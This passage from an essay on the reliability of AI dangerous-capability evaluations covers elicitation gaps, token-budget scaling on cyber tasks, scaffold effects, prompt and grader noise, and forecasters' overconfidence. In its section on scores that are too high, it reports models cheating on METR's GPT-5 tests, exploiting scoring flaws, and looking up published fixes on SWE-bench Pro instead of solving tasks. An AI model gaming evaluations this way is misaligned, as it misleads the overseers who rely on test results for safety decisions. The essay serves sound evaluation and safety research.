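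METR already works partly in this way. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR later judged that further development beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, and said this judgment relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and training. The judgment also assumed that existing trends would continue, and METR couldn't rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or a much larger training run.

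### Measuring the elicitation gap

An assumption about elicitation is easier to judge if someone has measured how much better elicitation has helped before. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published methods for improving finished models, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain,

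C′/C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the amount needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

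Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers may have picked benchmarks that favored their own methods. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into the models. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much today's models could still gain.

More recent work has focused on the computing budget during a test, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this budget at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 took five tests with much larger budgets than usual. The models could summarize their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They made five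 attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain | Still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | A few models |
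| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. At the same rate of improvement, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The gains behind the two large averages varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems.

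The cyber results are more worrying for anyone who wants an upper bound. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's earlier analysis, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford one.

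AISI found similar gains on longer attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on attacks against two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. Of the five models McFadyen and colleagues examined on the larger network, two did level off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

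The token budget also affects time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14. That is nearly three doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated earlier. The higher figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which is listed as 12 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

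Results from software engineering are more reassuring. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. These results suggest that the best-known alternatives wouldn't have improved these two models' performance much over METR's simple scaffolds, although a scaffold that nobody has built yet might.

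The choice of scaffold made more difference on GAIA's general assistant tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. On the 86 harder questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

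These gaps probably overstate the scaffold's effect somewhat. The highest of three noisy scores will exceed the lowest even if the scaffolds are equally good, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be little evidence of a real difference. One of the scaffolds also had different tools from the other two. On the other hand, three scaffolds are a tiny sample of those people could build.

AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit and seeing immediately whether it worked. This would explain why the gap differs so much between fields. HealthBench grades answers in medical conversations, so its flat results are weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of these recent experiments retrained a model, so they could have missed any gains from fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026)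 argues that a capability claim is only about a test configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation.

### Turning past gaps into a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, where a developer adds protections at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous. If a score of 50% would be dangerous, for example, the developer might act at 30%. The 20-point margin allows for improvements that outsiders could make after the test.

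Evaluators could use past elicitation gaps to decide how large this margin should be. For each past model, they would subtract the original test score from the best score that anyone got on the same tasks within, say, a year. If the new model's gap is exchangeable with the past gaps, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction implies that it will be no larger than the largest of nine past gaps with at least 90% probability, or the largest of 19 with at least 95%.

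It is better to measure the gaps in log-odds than in percentage points, because a model that scored 80% can't improve by 30 points. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming test with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more. The gap in log-odds is

log(0.622/0.378) − log(0.33/0.67) = 1.2.

If this were the largest gap on record, the allowance would raise a score of 30% to 59%, and a score of 80% to 93%. But the jump from 5% to 71% for GPT-4 Turbo is a gap of 3.8, which would raise 30% to 95%. Including that one case would make the upper bound almost useless. (The allowance covers only the elicitation gap, and sampling error comes on top of it.)

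An evaluator might leave the case out because it is old and the first scaffold was poor. That could be reasonable, but the bound would then depend on a decision about which past models are comparable. Newer models have also gained more from larger budgets, so a record based on older models may give too small an allowance. The best score within a year may also understate what a model could do, since it reflects only what people found and published.

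When only the budget differs, an evaluator can extrapolate from the model's own results. Suppose the example model solves 30% of cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 42% with 50 million, a gain of about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The developer could then declare that attackers won't use more than 500 million tokens per attempt or have a better scaffold, and that the trend continues to that point. Under these assumptions, the model would solve about 51% of the tasks. At AISI's prices, each 500-million-token attempt would cost roughly $100, so others can judge whether the limit is realistic.

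In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy asked for something close to this, namely evaluations that establish reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". This goal is weaker than an upper bound on everything a model could ever do, which Barnett and Thiergart consider impossible. It may be enough for assessing misuse risk, because real attackers also have limited budgets.

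Barnett and Thiergart have a different objection to safety buffers. Some developers' buffers rely on models showing a weaker, precursor capability some time before the dangerous one. The two capabilities could appear together, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. A new elicitation method might also raise both at once, so that a model crosses the whole buffer without further training. A margin based on past elicitation gaps covers this only if earlier methods caused jumps of similar size.

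### Scores that are too high

The argument for lower bounds holds only if recorded successes are real. *Quantifying detection rates* explicitly assumes that tests never produce false positives, and notes that relaxing this assumption would be useful. In practice, models sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons. METR detected many cases of cheating when it tested GPT-5. If 3 of the 12 successes in the 40-task example came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the model solved only 9 tasks, and the 95% lower bound falls from 18% to 12%.

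Contamination has the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training. Automatic grading can also be too generous. METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

Some gains from better elicitation come partly from easier scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. The 15.5-point gain is a fair measure for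 an attacker who can check each answer, but it is too high for someone who has to guess which answer to trust.

The lower bound also depends on the choice of tasks. A model that reliably solves at least 18% of a set of tasks that are easy to grade and have no defenders might succeed in a far smaller share of real attacks. Its score is still a lower bound for similar tasks, but not for real-world harm.

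These problems don't refute the argument about elicitation, but they mean that evaluators have to justify a lower bound with checks. For a single alarming success, they can read the record of what the model did and repeat the attack. A success that passes both checks is strong evidence that the model can carry out that attack. For an average over many tasks, they need to look for cheating and leaked answers before relying on the lower end of the interval.

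### Bounds without probabilities

A developer can state a bound so loose that it will never be wrong, like a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%". Assumptions can make a bound uninformative in a subtler way. If a developer says that a model will stay below 51% unless someone builds a better scaffold, and it later reaches 60%, the developer can blame the scaffold. The statement was true, but it didn't help anyone who needed to know how likely a better scaffold was.

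Barnett and Thiergart still rely partly on probabilities. In *Declare and Justify*, they say that development of high-risk systems should stop unless experts judge the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". Experts therefore have to estimate that probability, and their estimate may be as overconfident as any interval.

A bound can be scored if it has a stated probability and the outcome has a date. The developer could state a 95th percentile for the best score that anyone will get from the model within a year, and evaluators could score it with the pinball loss. Suppose the best score turns out to be 45%. A developer that stated 51% gets a loss of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and one that stated 100% gets 0.05 × 55 = 2.75. If the best score is 60%, the developer that stated 51% gets a loss of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Over many models, this penalizes both bounds that are carelessly low and bounds that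 are too high to be informative. Some assumptions can't be scored by any date, such as the claim that evaluators have thought of every way a model could cause harm, but outside experts can still examine the reasons for them.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can give an upper bound below 100% only if the model fails some of the tasks. Failing all 40 tasks gave an upper bound of 7.2%. If a model solves all 40, the same calculation gives only a lower bound, and its success rate on such tasks is probably at least 93%. The results also don't show how well it would do on harder tasks.

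Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The upper ends of their time-horizon intervals therefore became very large, and AISI couldn't tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. Larger token budgets show more of what a model can do, but they make this problem worse because fewer tasks remain that the model can't solve.

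Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these are expensive, and new models may soon solve them too. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. It noted that leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath when it first came out, and that OpenAI's o3 had reportedly already scored 25%. A developer whose model solves every task can still argue that the model is below a threshold, for example because real attacks require skills that the tests left out. But that conclusion depends entirely on the declared assumptions, because the test scores no longer support it.

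## How much scores change between runs, prompts and test setups

A model that solved 12 of 40 cyber tasks might have solved 9 or 15, with the same abilities, if the evaluator had rerun the test, reworded the instructions or rented different computers. Such variation undermines an interval when it moves results on many tasks in the same direction, as a prompt that the model tends to misread can do, because the ordinary standard error leaves this out. The standard error does include anything that helps or hurts each task independently, such as luck on a single attempt.

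### Luck between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

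This is less than the ordinary error bar allows for. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with one scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual formula for a single run gives

√(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) = 2.1 points,

which is larger because it also covers the choice of tasks. Luck made up about half of the variance. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise, and anyone who had computed an ordinary interval would have reached the same conclusion.

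In a 40-task test with the same mix of luck and difficulty, the standard deviation between runs would be 5.3 points, or about two tasks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar values on AMC'23, a mathematics test that also has 40 questions. Over ten random seeds (the numbers used to start a random number generator), most models had standard deviations between 3 and 6 points. The paper also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points on small tests, but independent luck on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above √(0.25/30) = 9.1 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

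A model's average score can stay steady between runs while its results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent based on GPT-4. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each run but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An attacker who can keep retrying benefits even from tasks that the model solves only occasionally.

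Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove random variation between runs. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the software groups requests into batches, and a tiny difference can change a word early in an attempt and lead the agent to take different actions. Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at zero temperature, but DeepSWE-preview's score with the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, the kind of shift Miller warned about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy at zero temperature had a standard deviation of up to 9 points.

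Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. In 2024 Lovish Madaan and colleagues measured benchmark noise by comparing models that differed only in this seed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that such models all answer the same questions, so the comparison misses the noise that comes from the choice of questions. A training seed can also shift many answers together, and adding questions won't average out that effect. When Wang compared pairs of models with different training seeds, one question-answering test showed more statistically significant differences than chance would produce, and a commonsense test showed fewer.

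Predictions about the next model should account for chance differences between training runs, but an interval for an existing model should not, because the evaluator tests the copy that the developer plans to release. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model several times to measure these differences, so forecasters have to allow for them by judgment or from errors in past forecasts.

### Computers and software

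Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors. On AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 questions, one model's score varied by 8 points between clusters and another's by 6. Each score was an average over several random seeds, normally ten for this test. With ten seeds and the variation between seeds they report for these models, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 4 points between the highest and lowest clusters. The hardware effect may therefore be real, but it is probably smaller than the observed gaps.

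Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a better-controlled experiment. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any attempt that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly. With no limits, the score was 6 points higher.

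Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising them further added almost 4 of the 6 points, while failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the model could now install large software packages and use other methods that need a lot of memory. The generous limits made the test easier, so the extra points reflect what the model can do with more resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

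Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of network traffic, but haven't measured this.

What a model can look up during a test can affect its score more than what it has memorized. The coding software company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had often looked up the published fix for a SWE-bench Pro task instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Evaluation software can also affect scores through its prompts, length limits and method of extracting answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two software packages on AIME'24. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That gap could be due to chance, because each model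 was run with only three seeds.

### Prompt wording and crude answer matching

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that small formatting changes, such as different spacing or separators, could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If dangerous capability tests were that sensitive to formatting, an interval computed from one prompt would be almost useless.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this instability comes from crude scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates. Traditional scoring compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, or looks for an answer in one exact format, so it can mark a correct answer wrong. With this kind of scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points.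 When another language model judged whether each answer matched the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The range was probably 1.7 points.)

Good scoring doesn't require a language model. On a mathematics test where software checked whether two expressions were equivalent, model rankings were as stable across prompt templates as they were with a language-model judge. Messing's results also suggest that scoring can exaggerate the effect of prompts. Four prompts for MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the responses. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance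 from 2.7% to 70%.

Individual answers still change with the prompt. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human annotators checked 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks. At least one prompt template changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Average scores stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

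This helps explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing the correct answer, for instance by adding typos, quotation marks or irrelevant context. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to these changes, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But their measure counts every answer that flips, even if the flips cancel out in the average. They also ran each version only once, so the measure includes luck, which is why they describe it as an upper bound.

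The table shows how far the average score fell with the most harmful change of each type. The figures are percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Special characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
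| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Evaluators rarely write prompts full of typos, so the lower rows are more relevant to them. But even a 5-point shift from paraphrasing would matter near a threshold.

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are steadier. Claude Opus 4.5 was much steadier than the small Llama model, but GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost more points on average than Qwen3 32B. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

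Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks. They measure how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task as

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, one that it passes four times out of five counts as 0.36, and one that it passes half the time counts as 0. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to rephrasing and whether agents can tell when they will fail, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same group, adds that agents often cope well with software failures but stumble over reworded requests. A model that fails everything gets a perfect consistency score,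 so consistency can fall as a model begins to solve hard tasks. Low consistency is therefore no sign that a model is harmless.

### Graders

A computer can check whether an agent found a flag, but someone has to judge whether a written answer would help a person carry out a laboratory procedure, and graders differ in strictness.

Messing had three language models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe answers. Differences in these judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but differences in how it affected each judge accounted for another 12%. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models for language teaching, also attributes 27–33% of the variance in human practitioners'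 ratings to differences in their strictness.

Judges give much more similar scores when they have an answer key. When Hua and colleagues replaced a Gemini judge with one from OpenAI on the science test, no model's average score changed by more than 1 point. Grader noise is therefore likely to be small for short factual answers and large for open-ended advice.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, distinguishes relative error, which changes how the rated items rank, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all of them. Threshold decisions need the absolute error, as they do with scaffolds. Some judges also favor particular models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that this error shrinks only with more judges, not with more test questions.

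Averaging can't fix a wrong answer key or a faulty automatic check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI uses test results in decisions under its safety framework, and notes that flawed evaluations can therefore misrepresent the safety case for a model.

### What ten reruns buy

The effects of tasks, prompts and luck can be combined in one formula. Let n be the number of tasks, v the number of prompts and r the number of attempts at each task with each prompt. Then

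variance of the average score = T/n + P/v + I/(n × v) + L/(n × v × r).

T is the variance between tasks, P is the variance between the prompts' average scores, I is the variance from particular prompts suiting particular tasks, and L is the variance from luck. Messing's full formula also has terms for judges and temperature. Reruns raise r, which divides only L. Running one prompt ten times instead of once therefore cuts the luck term to a tenth but doesn't change the prompt term, P/v.

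In the 40-task example, luck contributed 0.07 to the variance per task and differences between tasks contributed 0.14. Suppose that 0.02 of the 0.14 came from the match between tasks and the one prompt the evaluator used, so that T = 0.12, I = 0.02 and L = 0.07. Suppose also that the average scores of equally reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so that P = 0.035² = 0.0012. (Messing estimated 3.5 points for the way individual models' scores shifted between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0.) With one prompt and one attempt per task, the variance is

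0.0030 + 0.0012 + 0.0005 + 0.0018 = 0.0065,

and the standard error is 8.0 points instead of 7.2. The next table compares ways to spend 400 attempts, and repeats the calculation for prompts that differ by only 1 point.

| Design | Standard error if prompts differ by 3.5 points | Standard error if they differ by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 prompt, 1 attempt (40 attempts in total) | 8.0 | 7.3 |
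| 40 tasks, 1 prompt, 10 attempts | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 40 tasks, 10 prompts, 1 attempt with each | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 400 tasks, 1 prompt, 1 attempt | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each, 10 prompts shared among them | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Adding new tasks reduces the standard error most, and spreading several prompts across them adds almost no expense. But tasks are expensive to write, and an evaluator who has only 40 should use a different prompt for each attempt. Even unlimited reruns of one prompt would leave a standard error of 6.9 points when scores differ by 3.5 points between prompts.

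Messing's experiments had similar results. On MMLU, the best plan was to add questions until they ran out and then add prompts. Spending two thirds of the budget on repeats made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For the AILuminate responses, using three judges and three prompts cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repetitions raised the cost to 120 times the original and removed only another 5%.

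Like any systematic error, the prompt term makes the ordinary interval less reliable as a test grows. With the numbers above and prompts that differ by 3.5 points, about 92% of ordinary 95% intervals from one prompt and 40 tasks would contain the model's average score over all reasonable prompts, but only about 72% would with 400 tasks. Messing found the same pattern in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, using language models as judges in place of the human voters. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 only 78% of them contained the target.

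Some published intervals leave out even the variation due to the choice of tasks. According to Messing, OpenAI's system cards use intervals based only on repeated attempts at the same problems, and OpenAI acknowledges in them that these intervals can be too narrow. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard also uses this kind of interval, which separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

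Reruns are more useful for comparing two similar models. Subtracting their scores question by question removes much of T, and most of what remains is luck. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant with one run per model and no matching of questions. With matched questions and scores averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough. This method doesn't help to show that a model is below a threshold, because a threshold is a fixed number with no question-by-question results to subtract.

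Every design needs repeated attempts, because evaluators can't separate L from I with a single attempt at each combination of task and prompt. They should estimate L from the results on each task rather than from the spread of a few total scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from per-task results.

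### The missing study of dangerous capability tests

Almost all of these figures come from general tests of programming, mathematics and knowledge. AILuminate covers dangerous subjects, but it scores whether a response is unsafe, not whether it would help someone cause harm. The main evidence from dangerous capability tests is AISI's finding that larger token budgets raise scores on cyber tasks, and the token budget is only one part of the test setup.

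These general results may apply better to some dangerous capability tests than to others. Cyber tasks scored by whether the model finds a flag have little grader noise, but they involve long attempts on real software, so luck and computing limits probably matter about as much as they do in programming tests. Differences between graders affect biology tests with written answers more. Prompt wording could matter more for both than it does for mathematics, because a small change may decide whether the model refuses. When a model fails every task, its scores show no variation between runs or prompts, even if a better prompt would have produced some successes.

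An evaluator could measure all these effects in one experiment. Each model could attempt 60 cyber tasks with ten prompts on two computing setups, twice in each combination. That would take 2,400 attempts per model and cost about $24,000, at the average of $10 that AISI paid per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. The tasks should be ones that current models solve some of the time, and the sample should include several models, since a prompt that suits one may not suit another. For biology, several experts and several language models could grade the same set of answers without seeing each other's marks. If the evaluator published the result of every attempt, others could estimate T, P, I and L for their own tests, though the evaluator might have to withhold the text of dangerous answers.

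## How often experts' intervals have missed

Someone has to judge how much better attackers will get at eliciting a model and how far the next model will depart from the trend, because test data can't show either. An interval that includes such a judgment is only as reliable as the judge's estimate of their own error. Overprecision means stating intervals that are too narrow for one's accuracy. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Much of this research used students and general-knowledge questions, so professionals' forecasts in their own field are a fairer guide to how often experts' intervals miss.

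### Economists

The longest record is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has questioned economists in the United States every quarter since 1968. For quantities such as inflation and output growth, the economists divide 100% probability among a list of ranges. Campbell and Moore analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time.

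These averages hide a strong pattern. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compared economists' stated uncertainty with their actual errors for predictions made at different lengths of time before the outcome. The table shows the results for annual output growth from 1983 to 2010. Uncertainty and error are standard deviations in percentage points of growth, and the intervals are centered on each economist's own prediction.

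| Quarters ahead | Stated uncertainty | Actual error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.66 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 95% |

The economists' actual error fell by about four fifths from the longest forecast horizon to the shortest, but their stated uncertainty fell by only about half. They were overconfident two years ahead and slightly underconfident in the final quarter. Clements suggests that they may not realize how much each quarter's published figures narrow the possibilities for the year.

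*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) found the same pattern in economists' forecasts from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors averaged two to four times the variance the economists had stated. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 75% of the time at a ratio of two, and 59% at a ratio of four. The ratios are imprecise, and for inflation the data are also compatible with perfect calibration.

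These figures are imprecise because there are far fewer outcomes than forecasts. Clements had more than 600 forecasts at eight quarters, but they covered only 28 years of growth, and the financial crisis had a large effect. Without the surveys from 2007 onward, the error of the average forecast at that distance falls from 1.60 to 1.21 points, while the stated uncertainty stays at about 1. Much of the overconfidence in growth forecasts therefore came from a single episode. That only weakly excuses the economists, because a two-year interval is supposed to allow for a crisis, just as an interval for next year's AI models should allow for a new training method.

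Giordani and Soderlind (2000) also concluded that economists underestimate uncertainty about inflation. They built intervals for 31 years of inflation from the average forecast and the typical economist's stated uncertainty. The 80% intervals contained the outcome in 68% of years, and the 90% intervals in 81%. With so few years, chance could explain these gaps.

Clements found little evidence that more confident economists were more accurate. Among 23 economists with long records, those who stated less uncertainty about growth did not reliably make smaller errors. For some longer-range inflation forecasts, the more confident economists made larger errors.

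### Finance chiefs

Company finance chiefs have a much worse record. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected 13,346 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the following year, from 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. Each respondent gave an expected return, a low value that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should have fallen between the low and high values 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time.

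Returns fell below the executives' intervals 31% of the time and above them 33% of the time, so optimism alone doesn't explain the misses. The intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that. They could have looked up the historical range, but most apparently trusted their own view of the coming year.

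The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals when markets were turbulent, but not by nearly enough. When an index of expected market volatility was below its median, 51% of returns fell inside the intervals, compared with only 23% when it was above its median.

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the executives were just bad with numbers by asking how many years $1 would take to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it. Those who made larger errors did not give narrower intervals for the stock market. Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to a typical survey responded, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. A separate study of Japanese chief executives also found that 36% of outcomes fell within their 80% intervals.

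### Physical constants

Physicists face a problem closer to that of AI evaluators, because they have to judge how much systematic error remains in a measurement. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors.

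In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometers per second for the speed of light, with an error of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely with each other, and all of them were too low. Similarly, if several evaluators get about the same score for a model with similar scaffolds, their agreement is weak evidence that a better scaffold wouldn't change the score.

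### Why weather forecasters did better

Weather forecasters show that experts can give well-calibrated intervals. Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* describes an experiment in which four experienced forecasters gave intervals for the day's highest or lowest temperature. A 1982 review by Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips gives the results for 132 forecasts in which the probability was fixed and the forecaster chose the interval's width. The 50% intervals contained the temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% intervals did so 73% of the time. In a later set of 432 forecasts, the figures were 54% and 79%. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

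Weather forecasters learn the outcome within about a day, and they repeat almost the same task every working day. In about a month, they can see as many outcomes as Clements had for 28 years of economic growth. Repetition matters because forecasters can learn little from one outcome about whether an interval had the right width.

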